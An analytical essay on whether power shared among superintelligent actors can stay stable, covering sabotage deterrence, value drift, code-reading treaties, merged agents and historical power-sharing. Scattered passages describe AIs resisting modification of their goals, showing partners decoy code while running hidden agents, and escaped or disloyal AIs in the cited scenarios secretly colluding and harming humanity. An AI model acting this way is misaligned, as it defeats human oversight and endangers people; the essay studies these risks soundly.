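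Power can also shift suddenly. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin argue that dictators gain personal power rapidly after a failed coup, which gives them a motive and an opportunity to weaken their allies. Allies who resist too early or too feebly may therefore bring about the outcome they feared. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* describes how, after the Cold War, coups became a less common way for autocrats to fall, partly because there were fewer military regimes, and revolts became more common. Threats to a power-sharing arrangement evidently depend on its surroundings, so a failure rate from one period may be a poor guide to another.

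Institutions such as ruling councils, parties and legislatures might stop a gradual seizure of power by making it visible. In Boix and Svolik's model, there is plenty to share except in a crisis, when there is nothing, and only the ruler knows whether there is a crisis. Suppose that crises occur in 20% of periods, and that the ruler falsely claims one in 10% of the periods without one. About 29% of his claims are then false. His allies would usually be wrong to rebel when he claims a crisis, but if they never rebelled, they would encourage him to lie more. A council that meets regularly and opens the accounts to its members removes much of the doubt about whether a crisis is real.

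But the council works only while the allies could still rebel. Boix and Svolik predict that rulers will abandon institutions when power shifts far enough in their favour, and report supporting data on legislatures in dictatorships. They also find that dictators with institutions last longer and survive economic downturns better. Jun Koga Sudduth, in *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow*, disputes the common belief that such bodies protect a dictator from coups. It is hard to tell from the record alone whether councils help, because strong allies may both demand a council and restrain the ruler themselves, so the council could look effective without doing anything.

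A council is not enough on its own. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) argues that a ruler shares power only if the deal itself ensures that breaking it would hurt him. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens well-paid government jobs in return for staying out of politics, but these jobs give them no way to make the ruler keep his side of the deal. By this standard, a superintelligence that gave its partners half of everything it produced but kept all the computers would be sharing its income but not its power.

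The obvious remedy is to give the partners the means to defend their share, but they could use the same means to attack. Rebels who keep their weapons under a peace settlement, for example, can punish a ruler who cheats them, but they can also overthrow him. Meng and colleagues conclude that a ruler will share power only when the other side could punish him for refusing, would not attack him if he agreed, and would not require him to give up too much. Well-intentioned actors should find the second condition easier to meet. They could also look for defences that are of little use in an attack, such as a right to cut off their own region's energy but nobody else's.

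### Deterrence by sabotage

An actor could respond to a rival's rise by threatening to sabotage whatever is driving it, instead of going to war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major states may soon use such threats to deter one another from building superintelligent AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They present it as a description of states' existing incentives, not as a call to attack anyone, and believe it could stay stable if carefully maintained.

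*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a series of increasingly severe attacks. A state might begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting a rival's AI model, and in extreme cases might destroy data centres or the supply of chips. Precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. None of these was mutual, so they show that states will sabotage a dangerous project, but not that two rivals can live for long under the threat of sabotage by each other.

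In the running example, sabotage would consume fewer of B's resources than war. B would only have to keep its own chance of winning from falling below about 0.44, which doesn't require defeating A. If sabotage either stops the shift completely or fails completely, a selfish B would prefer it to fighting now only if it worked at least about four times in five, even if it consumed no resources.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that a stable arrangement requires each side to be able to see and sabotage what the other is doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recommends deterrence over a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because each side would slow the other down instead of speeding itself up. But it warns that covert sabotage may become infeasible as surveillance improves. If AGI projects also became resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain,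 a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable.

Superintelligent actors would have even more trouble using sabotage as a deterrent. A state with nuclear weapons responds to an attack, which is hard to miss, but these actors would have to respond to research, which might consist of one mind having an idea. The backup copies that would protect a peaceful actor from a surprise attack would also protect a secret project from sabotage. The actors might get round this by keeping copies of their minds in many places, while agreeing to confine any research that could produce a sudden leap to a few sites that all of them can reach. They would still have to trust that no such research was going on elsewhere.

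Sabotage also has no natural stopping point, because an actor that can halt a rival's rise can usually set the rival back as well. If the setback is large enough, the rival has the same reason to go to war that B had. Mistakes would do harm even between friends, since the computers that B suspected and destroyed might have been designing medicines. A well-intentioned actor would be slower to attack on doubtful evidence, and a rival that knew this could exploit it.

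Guarding against a rival indefinitely is also expensive. In 1953, as Powell recounts, President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State about the forces needed to deter the Soviet Union. He feared that paying for them with no end in sight would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship, and that it might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment. The United States never started one. Its leaders may have judged that a nuclear war would be far more destructive than continuing to pay for deterrence. A superintelligence that expected a quick and nearly harmless victory might decide differently.

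### When one partner may be misaligned

Carlsmith doubts that power shared with misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of the people they are meant to serve, would last. Powell's model partly supports him. Such a system and its human partners would each place little or no value on a world run by the other, so their overlap would be far below 0.78. They might remain at peace while the balance of power was stable, but any large shift would give the declining side a reason to attack. People would be the declining side if the AI improved itself faster than they could improve their defences.

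This argument doesn't apply directly to actors that all mean well, provided they know this about each other. Suppose B thinks there is a four in five chance that A is benevolent, with an overlap of 0.85, and a one in five chance that A is misaligned, with no overlap. B's expected overlap is then 0.68. Faced with the fall from 0.5 to 0.2, B would attack a partner it believed was probably benevolent.

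## Value drift in copies and successors

Value drift is gradual change in what an actor, its copies or its successors aim at. Partners who once wanted nearly the same things can come to disagree, even if nobody breaks a promise. Even if B is right to trust A today, it may be wrong to trust what A will become. An agreement suits the actors as they are when they make it, but all of them will change over centuries, and they can't bargain in advance over disagreements that don't exist yet.

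### How partners become different parties

Learning is the mildest cause of value drift. An actor that spends a decade studying insects may come to care about them, while its partners do not. An actor can also rewrite parts of its own mind, perhaps to think faster, and change a motive by accident. If it copies itself, one copy may run courts while another runs mines, and the two will draw different lessons from their work. Or it may design a better mind and hand over its role, so that its partners must deal with a mind that never made the agreement.

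Tiny changes can add up to undo a peace that looked very safe. Suppose A and B start with a value overlap of 0.95, and each revision of A's mind lowers it by 1%. In the earlier example, preventive war became attractive below an overlap of about 0.78. The overlap first falls below that level after 20 revisions, when it is 0.95 × 0.99^20, or about 0.777. This takes two centuries if A revises itself once a decade, but less than five months if it does so every week.

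Two copies of a single mind start with an overlap of 1, but if both change independently at the same rate, they pass the same threshold after 13 revisions each.

More careful revision only delays the problem. If each revision reduces the overlap by 0.1% instead of 1%, A and B reach the threshold after 198 revisions instead of 20. Regular correction works better. Suppose A keeps an unchanged copy of its earlier self for comparison and, after each revision, restores a tenth of the overlap lost since the start. With a loss of 1% per revision, the overlap then levels off at about 0.87, above the threshold.

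Distance makes it harder to correct a copy or successor. Millidge points out that a mind's size limits its speed, because its parts can't exchange signals faster than light. A mind that filled a shell of machines around a star might have one thought every few minutes. If it stretched to the next star, each thought would take years, so it would have to send a separate mind instead and hope that the new mind stayed loyal. A question and its answer would take more than eight years to travel between them. A distant mind that revised itself once a month would go through about a hundred revisions in that time.

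Millidge concludes that the rate at which values diverge limits how large an actor with a single set of values can become. An actor that expected its probes to develop different values would have little reason to send them. But if it doesn't send them, it leaves the distant stars to the actors least concerned about divergence.

### Why a capable actor would guard its goals

There is a good argument that a capable actor would prevent this drift. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the formal statements of what they want, from modification. An agent judges a proposed change by its current goals, and a future self with different goals will usually do worse by them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being changed to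 want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

A superintelligence that reasoned like this would test each revision before adopting it and keep backups in case of a mistake. Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, suggests that a self-improving AI would face its own version of the problem people face with AI, since it would have to make sure that a much more capable successor still pursued its goals. It might therefore prefer to improve its tools and its cooperation with others rather than its own code. This would slow drift, though better tools can still shift the balance of power.

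Even a perfectly careful actor would sometimes accept a change in its values. Suppose A can adopt a design that is 20% more capable, but A thinks the new mind would use any given power only 90% as well as A would. A expects 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 from the change, compared with 1 from staying the same, so it accepts. After ten such changes, it is about six times as capable. If the losses compound, the final mind uses power only 35% as well by A's original standards, but the result is still more than twice as good as if A had never changed. B now has a partner that is six times as capable and may share far fewer of B's values.

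Pressure from others can also change an actor's goals. Self-Aware Systems notes that a very poor system might accept payment to promote someone's products, and that a defeated one would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. In a shared world, a weak member might adopt some of a strong neighbour's values in return for protection. The two would then get on better, but a third member might be in more danger, because allies with the same values have no reason to turn on each other after expelling it.

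### Goals too vague to guard

The chess robot's goal is easy to preserve because everyone can tell what counts as chess, but a well-intentioned actor's goals, such as helping people to flourish, leave many questions open. For example, the original actor may never have had to decide whether someone who makes a thousand copies of herself counts as one person or a thousand. Two successors could then answer differently and both be faithful to the original.

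The interpretation of a value can change while its wording stays the same. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, when flogging was an ordinary punishment. Americans have never amended that ban, but their courts now read it very differently. A superintelligence could likewise reinterpret its stated goals one case at a time while passing every check that they were intact. It would also be using its current understanding of kindness to judge whether that understanding had changed.

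An archived copy of the original mind could give a second opinion, but only on questions it can understand. If the actor has since discovered a new kind of experience, the old copy may have no useful opinion about it.

Other actors want their values to change. An actor that is still working out what is good would defeat its own purpose by fixing its current opinions permanently. It can instead protect a method of reflection, such as hearing all sides before deciding, but then neither it nor its partners know what values that method will produce. A partner might reasonably prefer an actor whose fixed values it knows to a wiser one whose future values it can't predict. That preference could do great harm if the partner and the actor it prefers are both wrong about something important today.

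### When competition chooses the direction

The changes described so far have no particular direction, so they partly cancel out. Suppose each revision moves A's values one step, and overlap with B falls by 0.01 for each step of distance from the starting point. If every step goes in the same direction, the overlap falls from 0.95 to 0.78 in 17 steps. If the directions are random and independent, the distance typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the same fall takes about 289. Competition is dangerous because it can push many small changes in the same direction.

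Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will apply to AI systems because it needs only three conditions, none of them biological: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems should meet all three, and their generations could pass in minutes. Selection then favours traits that help a system spread. An AI that will never break the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught, so the second will tend to do better. It need not intend any harm, just as lions need not be wicked to leave more descendants by killing other males' cubs.

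Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" makes a broader version of the argument. He imagines an island that fills with rats until food is scarce. Rats that give up art to spend more time looking for food leave more descendants, and within a few generations no rat makes art. Alexander thinks four things have held such processes back: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and markets and elections that reward satisfying people. He expects technology to weaken these restraints and concludes that only a single power with good values could stop such processes permanently.

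Actors that reinvest everything gain share faster when other actors spend more of their income on their values. Suppose a reinvestor grows by 10% a year, while a generous actor that spends a twentieth of its income on people who can't repay it grows by 9.5%. If reinvestors start with 1% of the world's resources, they hold half after about a thousand years. If the generous actor spends half of its income this way, they reach half in about a century.

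A patient, benevolent actor could avoid falling behind by reinvesting everything now and being generous later. But it would have to wait until its rivals stopped competing, and the people who need help now would not get it. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that niceness could win if people were, say, only 95% selfish. That may be true where a little kindness returns at least as much as it uses, but in the example above the generous actor is 95% selfish and still loses.

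Selection also needs a population, so it would have almost no effect on five superintelligences that lived for ever, never copied themselves and held fixed shares of the world. If each consisted of millions of copies, selection could act among the copies instead. Copies that demanded more computing power might get it and use it to make more copies like themselves. Millidge calls this "mind cancer" and thinks a large mind would need defences against it, much as a body does. Without them, an actor's partners could end up dealing with its greediest copies.

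### What competition can preserve

Millidge thinks that Alexander's argument would also rule out human kindness, which evolved under harsh competition. A group whose members cooperate can beat individuals who fight one another, so competition can favour affection and loyalty. It can also favour anger at cheats, since groups that punish cheating last longer. He also thinks that relaxing the competition would carry some risk, because minds under no pressure drift at random and most random changes are for the worse.

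He also argues that competition can leave more than one type of winner. Many kinds of plankton coexist in a nearly uniform ocean despite fierce competition. Energy spent on one ability can't be spent on another, which encourages species to specialise, and each new species creates opportunities for others. When a species becomes very common, its rivals gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, much as weaker powers gain by uniting against a leader.

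This cooperation depends on conditions that AI systems might not meet:

| Condition for cooperation | What Millidge expects of AI systems |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Gaps may become very large, though the strongest may still be weaker than all the others together |
| Gains from dealing with one another | Smaller if each system pursues a single narrow goal |
| Some way to catch cheats | Possibly excellent, if systems can read one another's thoughts |
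| Memory and repeated dealings | Better than among people |
| Good communication | Far better than speech |
| Limited computing power | May fail, if systems can calculate each time whether cheating would pay |

Meeting a condition for cooperation too fully can also have drawbacks. If cheating became impossible, AI systems might cooperate very closely and no longer need many of the values that people developed to prevent cheating. If they could recalculate everything each time, they might keep every promise forever while still waiting for the best moment to break one. One reader of Millidge's talk objected that even simple minds drop a habit once it stops being useful, so only an actor that values friendship for its own sake can be relied on as a friend.

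The plankton are good evidence that competition can preserve variety, but not that it preserves kindness. Nature's variety includes parasites. One of Hendrycks's examples is the lancet liver fluke, which makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat it.

Hendrycks and Millidge disagree less about relations among AI systems than the titles of their papers suggest. Hendrycks accepts that AI systems could come to cooperate with one another because each would have something to offer. He worries mainly that people would have nothing to offer in return. He also warns that competition between groups can make their members kind to one another and vicious to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees. Five powers at peace could similarly split into two hostile blocs, with peace only inside each bloc.

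Ammann goes further than Millidge and calls many of the values people fear losing "load-bearing", meaning that coalitions need honesty, respect and tolerance to work well. In the growth example, this protects honesty but not generosity. Suppose actors that keep their agreements gain an extra percentage point of growth from trade, and everyone refuses to trade with cheats. Generous, honest actors then grow by 10.5% a year and ruthless cheats by 10%. But honest actors that give nothing away grow by 11%, so after about a thousand years they too rise from 1% of the world to half.

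The actors could prevent this drift by removing the advantage of giving nothing. They could require every member to spend the same share of its income on others, or require all members to grow at the same rate. They would have to adopt the rule while there were still enough generous members to support it, and apply it to copies and colonies as well as to themselves.

### Two novels about a divided mind

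In Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013), one person, Anaander Mianaai, rules an interstellar empire called the Radch through thousands of linked bodies and is secretly at war with herself. The novel traces the split to her destruction of the Garseddai, a people who had resisted her with unusually powerful weapons. Part of her came to favour reform and an end to conquest, while another part wanted the empire to go on as before. She split without any copying error, because the destruction raised a question that her old values had not settled and different parts of her answered it differently.

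The split lasts for centuries because both sides hide it. Each uses the same face and authority to give secret orders, and tampers with the minds of ships so that they will keep its secrets. Admitting the division would mean open war, so Anaander keeps acting as one person. The heroine, Breq, is the last surviving body of a starship that Anaander destroyed, and she finally brings the conflict into the open by telling Anaander about it to her face. Anaander could not have been relied on to monitor her own bodies, because the bodies doing the monitoring were also hiding the split.

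Dennis E. Taylor's *Heaven's River* (2020) shows a slower, visible kind of drift. A software engineer named Bob has become a computer mind that runs a self-copying space probe. Each copy differs slightly from the one before, which the characters call replicative drift, and by the 24th generation some barely resemble the original. A faction called Starfleet objects so strongly to interference with less advanced species that it attacks the network the other Bobs depend on. If each generation lost 1%, two lines that were each 24 generations from their common ancestor would have an overlap of about 0.62.

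The Bobs notice the drift long before it becomes dangerous, but they have little reason to stop it. The early copies take different names and interests and mostly enjoy one another's company. They have no government to limit copying, and correcting a copy would mean altering a person's mind against his will. They also keep trusting copies they don't know because those copies are Bobs too. Taylor needed a civil war for his plot, so the novel isn't evidence of how often harmless differences become dangerous. It does show that noticing drift is not enough if nobody has agreed beforehand how to respond.

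### Diocletian's four emperors

Human institutions have to survive a more ordinary kind of replacement. In 293, the Roman emperor Diocletian, who had already appointed Maximian as co-emperor, added two junior rulers, Constantius and Galerius, forming what historians call the Tetrarchy. Each of the four took charge of part of the empire and its armies, and marriages tied the junior rulers to the senior ones. For twelve years they fought usurpers and foreign enemies without going to war with one another.

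On 1 May 305 Diocletian abdicated and made the reluctant Maximian do the same. The junior rulers moved up, and two new men, Severus and Maximinus, took their places. These appointments passed over Constantine and Maxentius, the grown sons of Constantius and Maximian. When Constantius died the next year, his army proclaimed Constantine emperor. Maxentius then seized power in Rome, and Maximian came out of retirement to join him. Severus marched against them, but many of his soldiers deserted, and he died soon afterward. Wars continued intermittently until 324, when Constantine became sole ruler.

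The timing suggests that Diocletian's authority had held the system together. Maximian had obeyed him for nearly twenty years, and the two junior rulers owed him their positions. But his departure was also the first succession the four had to manage, so the collapse could have come from the lack of a succession rule that the armies accepted. Soldiers preferred their commander's son to a stranger chosen by somebody else, and might have done so even with Diocletian still in office.

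A conference at Carnuntum in 308 partly tested how far Diocletian's personal influence reached. He attended without taking back his office, and Maximian, his old partner, agreed to retire again. Constantine and Maximinus, two younger men who owed their power to others, refused the lower ranks they were offered. Diocletian had designed a system for sharing power among men who were loyal to him, and their successors did not share that loyalty.

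Diocletian might have learned sooner that his succession was failing if he had stayed in office while Maximian alone retired. A group of superintelligent actors could likewise replace its members one at a time, so that those remaining would notice a failed succession while they were still strong enough to repair it.

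## Mergers, binding treaties and common enforcers

Most of the dangers described so far arise because actors can't be sure what their partners intend or can't bind themselves to behave well later. Human rulers have always faced both problems. Superintelligent actors that run on computers might escape them, because they could read each other's code and rewrite their own so that they keep their promises. Two of them could also merge into a single agent, or several could build a new agent to enforce their agreements.

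### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how two players can cooperate without trust if each submits a computer program that can read the other's. The players face a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Instead of choosing a move themselves, they submit programs that read each other's text and then move. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program faces one that cheats, and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though there is no later round in which to punish anyone.

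In the repeated game, the threat of punishment deterred only patient actors, and only if the victim would survive to punish them. Here the punishment comes at the same moment as the breach, so even a very impatient actor has reason to cooperate.

Requiring identical text is fragile, since two actors who wrote their programs separately might cheat each other over a difference in spacing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) avoids this problem with FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

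Two differently written FairBots cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of logic can prove that a statement would be true if a proof of it existed, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of it existed, both would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a proof does exist, so they find it and cooperate.

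Programs that read each other can also sustain very unequal outcomes, as the folk theorem suggests. If A's program cheats at random three times in five and B's always cooperates, they get the earlier split of 4.2 for A and 1.2 for B. B accepts this because A's program would be certain to cheat if B submitted any other program. Reading each other's code helps actors keep an agreement but doesn't help them choose one, so they could still arrive with incompatible commitments.

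### True copies and hidden agents

All of this assumes that the program each player reads is the one that will act. A superintelligence could show its partner a harmless program and run a different one. Its owner gets 5 instead of 3 if the decoy works, but only 1 if inspectors catch it, because the other side then cheats too. Using a decoy has no advantage when the chance of catching it is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), which is 0.5 here. The same fraction was the lowest discount factor that sustained cooperation in the repeated game, so good inspection can substitute for patience. The required chance of detection rises with the payoff from a successful decoy. If that payoff were 100, inspectors would have to catch 98% of decoys.

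An actor could also run exactly the code it showed its partners and keep a second agent on a hidden computer. The first agent would comply fully with the treaty while the second built weapons. Partners would therefore have to inspect physical infrastructure as well as the code, including every factory and power source large enough to matter.

A superintelligent mind may also be too complicated for the others to prove anything about. The actors could avoid this problem by giving control of their most dangerous equipment to small programs that all of them can check. They could also build a new agent together, watching one another write every line, and then transfer their resources to it. Nobody would have to take the new agent's code on trust, although an actor might still hold some resources back.

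### Averaging two sets of values

A values handshake goes further. Two agents replace themselves with one agent that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. If *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> measure how good an outcome is for A and for B, the merged agent maximises

*w* *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) *U*<sub>B</sub>,

where *w* is the weight on A's goals. As Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explain, a theorem by John Harsanyi supports this formula when A and B have the same beliefs. Every efficient policy, meaning one that nobody could change to help one party without hurting the other, then maximises such a sum for some fixed *w*.

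A merged agent has no partner to fear or guard against. Later shifts in power between A and B don't matter, because neither exists any more. The merged agent can also look for outcomes that combine their values, such as the world of blissful, wise people described earlier.

A party's share of resources need not match its weight, though. Suppose A and B both value resources in proportion to the amount they get, and *w* is 0.51. A unit of resources adds 0.51 to the sum if it serves A's goals and 0.49 if it serves B's, so the merged agent spends everything on A's goals. At exactly 0.5, every division of resources gives the same sum. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) points out that weights alone can't always determine a single compromise, and suggests slightly adjusting the parties' utility functions so that they can. He adds that an agent serving only A would also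 count as efficient. The parties must therefore check separately that each does better than it would without a deal.

### Weight that follows the better forecaster

Critch's main result concerns parties with different beliefs. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. An equal split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no robot that keeps fixed weights on their utilities can give them both 27.

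More generally, Critch proved that an efficient merged agent uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party's goals. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to each new observation, so weight moves towards whoever predicts better.

Suppose A and B merge with equal weights but disagree about a new source of energy, which the merged agent will test twice. A gives each test an 80% chance of success and B gives it 40%, regardless of the other test's result. If the first test succeeds, the weights change from 1:1 to 0.8:0.4, so A has two-thirds of the total weight. If the second also succeeds, A has four-fifths.

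| Results | Probability according to A | Probability according to B | A's final weight | B's final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests succeed | 64% | 16% | 80% | 20% |
| One succeeds | 32% | 48% | 40% | 60% |
| Both fail | 4% | 36% | 10% | 90% |

Each party starts with a weight of 50% and expects to finish with about 64% on average. Suppose the value of a share is logarithmic in its size, so that the merged agent divides resources in proportion to the weights. A then values the deal as much as a guaranteed 59% of the world, and B values it as much as a guaranteed 58%, so both are glad to sign.

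Suppose both tests succeed. B had allowed a 16% chance of this, so it need not conclude that it was wrong, but its goals now get only 20% of the world. If B still existed separately and could leave with half of the resources, losing a tenth of them on the way, it would have 45%, so it would want to leave. Critch and Russell therefore say that contracts of this kind could help negotiations if the parties stay willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. A full values handshake avoids the problem because B no longer exists to regret the deal, but this also means nobody is left to object if the merged agent turns out to be faulty.

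The shift can go much further. If the agent runs twenty tests and sixteen succeed, as A would expect, B's weight falls to about 0.1%. The agent then acts almost entirely on A's values, even though the partnership began as an equal one and nobody broke its rules. This happens only if B never learns from the results. If B revised its beliefs after each test, its predictions would soon resemble A's and the weights would settle.

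Well-intentioned actors might refuse an efficient merger on these terms, because skill at predicting energy tests isn't evidence of better values. A cruel partner's values would gain weight as fast as a kind partner's if their forecasts were equally accurate. The actors could guarantee each set of values a minimum weight, but they would give up some of the gains that each expects from betting. Each party could also get better terms by misreporting its beliefs or its alternatives to a deal, and Critch leaves open how to prevent this.

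### When capable actors would still fight

In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni described three reasons why AGIs might fight despite being very capable. War might not be costly by the AGIs' own standards, in which case there is no settlement they would all prefer to war. AGIs might become able to fight a costly war before they become able to avoid one. Or they might have the means to avoid war but not use them.

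The first possibility hardly applies to actors who dislike destruction, unless one of them thinks that peace would let the other do something monstrous. The second is more worrying, because destroying a computer is probably easier than proving what is running on it. A treaty that depends on the actors reading each other's minds perfectly is no use to them if they must first get through a dangerous decade without that ability.

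The third can happen because openness has risks. An actor that tells its partner where its backup copies are makes it easier for the partner to destroy them all, and one that lets a rival read its mind reveals which threats would make it give in. The actors might therefore keep secrets that they would share if nobody could exploit them. They could give those secrets to a jointly built program that works out the odds of a war, announces a settlement and then erases itself. The program would have to read both sides' secrets accurately, which again requires true copies and no hidden forces.

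### Checking that a treaty holds

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, illustrates how disruptive inspection might be. After a near-war in 2027, the leading countries agree to halt AI development. Until factories can produce chips that run only an approved program, the countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. They cut the fast cables between the remaining machines to prevent their use for training new AI systems, and let foreign inspectors watch. The economy suffers badly. Intelligence agencies search for hidden computers and hope that these amount to less than 5% of the total. Even 5% would be about half as much computing power as the treaty leaves running openly, and the hidden machines would still have their fast cables.

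Inspectors could also question the people in charge. A LessWrong post, *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* (2026), argues that machine learning could produce lie detectors far more reliable than the polygraph. Some might need only a person's writing or a video, others a brain scan or even surgery. Governments could use them to look for secret AI projects, verify weapons declarations, or check that inspectors are not spies. But according to the post, neither side is likely to trust a detector built by the other. The Chinese government, for example, would not rely on one from an American start-up, so the parties would probably have to develop it together.

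Even a good detector would accuse many honest parties if lies were rare. Suppose 1% of declarations are false, and the detector catches 95% of lies but also flags 5% of true statements. Only about 16% of flagged statements would then be lies. The parties would face the same problem as Green and Porter's cartels, which have to punish members that have probably done nothing wrong.

The post notes that what people sincerely say they would do is a poor guide to what they do under extreme pressure. The same applies to a rising power's sincere promise of restraint.

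Faster detection does not always help either. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, summarises a study of how rivals might agree to stop racing. When one side has to stop first, faster detection makes stopping safer, because a reasonable rival will learn of it sooner and stop too. When both are supposed to stop at once, faster detection also makes it less risky for each to keep going until the other has visibly stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. A treaty therefore needs an agreed order of steps as well as good detection.

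### Three stories about treaties between machines

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, has two endings. In the darker one, an American and a Chinese superintelligence, neither loyal to its makers, solve the problem of trusting each other by designing a successor called Consensus-1. People believe it will keep the peace between their countries, but it actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' own aims, to which humans were never a party. The peace between the AIs holds, but Consensus-1 later kills almost everyone because people are in its way.

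The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario borrows Consensus-1 to enforce a bargain among three AIs. Elara-3 serves the United States and is loyal to its makers. Its opponents are Deep-2, which runs much of China's AI research, and Agent-4, an escaped American system. Both secretly pursue their own goals. The two threaten war with conventional and biological weapons, then offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each. Consensus-1 will also enforce a public treaty on AI development.

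These terms are generous to the weaker side. The AI Futures Project says that Deep-2 and Agent-4 would probably lose a war, and shortly before the talks the two AIs put their own chance of taking over at 10%. In Fearon's model, a side with a 10% chance of winning can get 75% only if its opponent values the losses from war at 65% or more of everything at stake. Elara-3's goodwill makes peace possible and lets its opponents take most of the gains. Elara-3 accepts because it hates the death and destruction that a war would bring and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything.

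Before this bargain, Deep-2 and Agent-4 had cooperated without an enforcer. Hundreds of thousands of their copies worked together in one organisation, and neither could have seized power alone. The scenario's author says each would have betrayed the other as soon as it could win by itself. Mutual dependence would not have restrained Elara-3, which was about to become much stronger than both, so the three needed a more durable arrangement. The author first tried endings without Consensus-1, or with a different version of it, and ran into problems with both. He isn't sure whether this reflects something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

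In Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, on Slate Star Codex, superintelligences reach an agreement without an enforcer or inspections. A newly built superintelligence called 9-tsiak assumes that an older, stronger one exists and will destroy it. It simulates this rival to negotiate a surrender, planning to threaten it with terrible weapons. The simulated rival replies that it was just as frightened when it first woke up, because it didn't know it was the oldest. Each would therefore agree, before knowing which of them is stronger, that the stronger will protect the weaker one's values. They can do this through a values handshake or by leaving each other separate territories. They also promise to spare any civilisation that might one day build another superintelligence, which is why, in the story, aliens have never disturbed Earth. They will destroy any superintelligence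 that refuses to make the same promise.

The bargain is attractive to a superintelligence that doesn't yet know its position, just as insurance is attractive to people who don't know whose house will burn. But a simulated partner can agree only to what the simulator thinks it would agree to. The real oldest superintelligence would eventually discover its position, and nobody could then make it keep its word. One reader of Slate Star Codex objected that an existing superintelligence could make peace with its existing rivals and still conquer every civilisation that had not yet built one. Another pointed out that an agent that values resources in proportion to their amount would prefer a slightly better than even chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half. By Fearon's argument, that holds only if war uses up or destroys almost none of the resources.

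Outsiders do well only in Alexander's story, because any civilisation might produce a future member. In *AI 2027* they die, and in the 2026 scenario humanity permanently loses three-quarters of space and the governments that trusted Deep-2 and Agent-4 are overthrown. The three stories are not independent evidence that such bargains work, since Alexander helped to write two of them and the third borrows its enforcer from *AI 2027*. The 2026 scenario says that its treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed into world war, and that the peaceful version was chosen largely because it was easier to work out.

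### Guarantors after civil wars

Human factions that want to stop fighting face a similar difficulty. Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), found that negotiations ended 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20% of civil wars. She explains the gap as a commitment problem. States that make peace can withdraw and keep their armies, but the sides in a civil war usually have to disband theirs and live under one government, which leaves whichever side disarms first unable to defend itself against the other. In her cases, talks always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the settlement and usually failed when none did.

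Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many of four things each agreement divided: political office, territory, military command and economic resources. Peace was more likely to last when an agreement divided more of them. They think that several kinds of sharing make former enemies feel secure enough to keep the peace without outside help.

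Guarantees and long lists of provisions could both look more effective than they are, because outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look promising, and enemies who trust each other a little may agree to share more. Thirty-eight cases are also too few to separate many causes. Still, the two findings complement each other, since a guarantor can protect the parties while they disarm, and dividing several kinds of power can leave each party with some protection afterwards.

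The guarantor of a civil war settlement comes from outside the country and usually wants to go home. Superintelligent actors that already control the world have no outsider to call on, so they would have to build a guarantor, which would then remain among them.

### Who restrains the enforcer

Cyprus shows how guarantors can endanger a settlement they promised to protect. When the island became independent in 1960, its constitution divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the settlement. The power-sharing government broke down in 1963. In 1974 the military regime in Greece, also a guarantor, backed a coup against the Cypriot president. Turkey then invaded, citing its rights as a guarantor, and still occupies about a third of the island.

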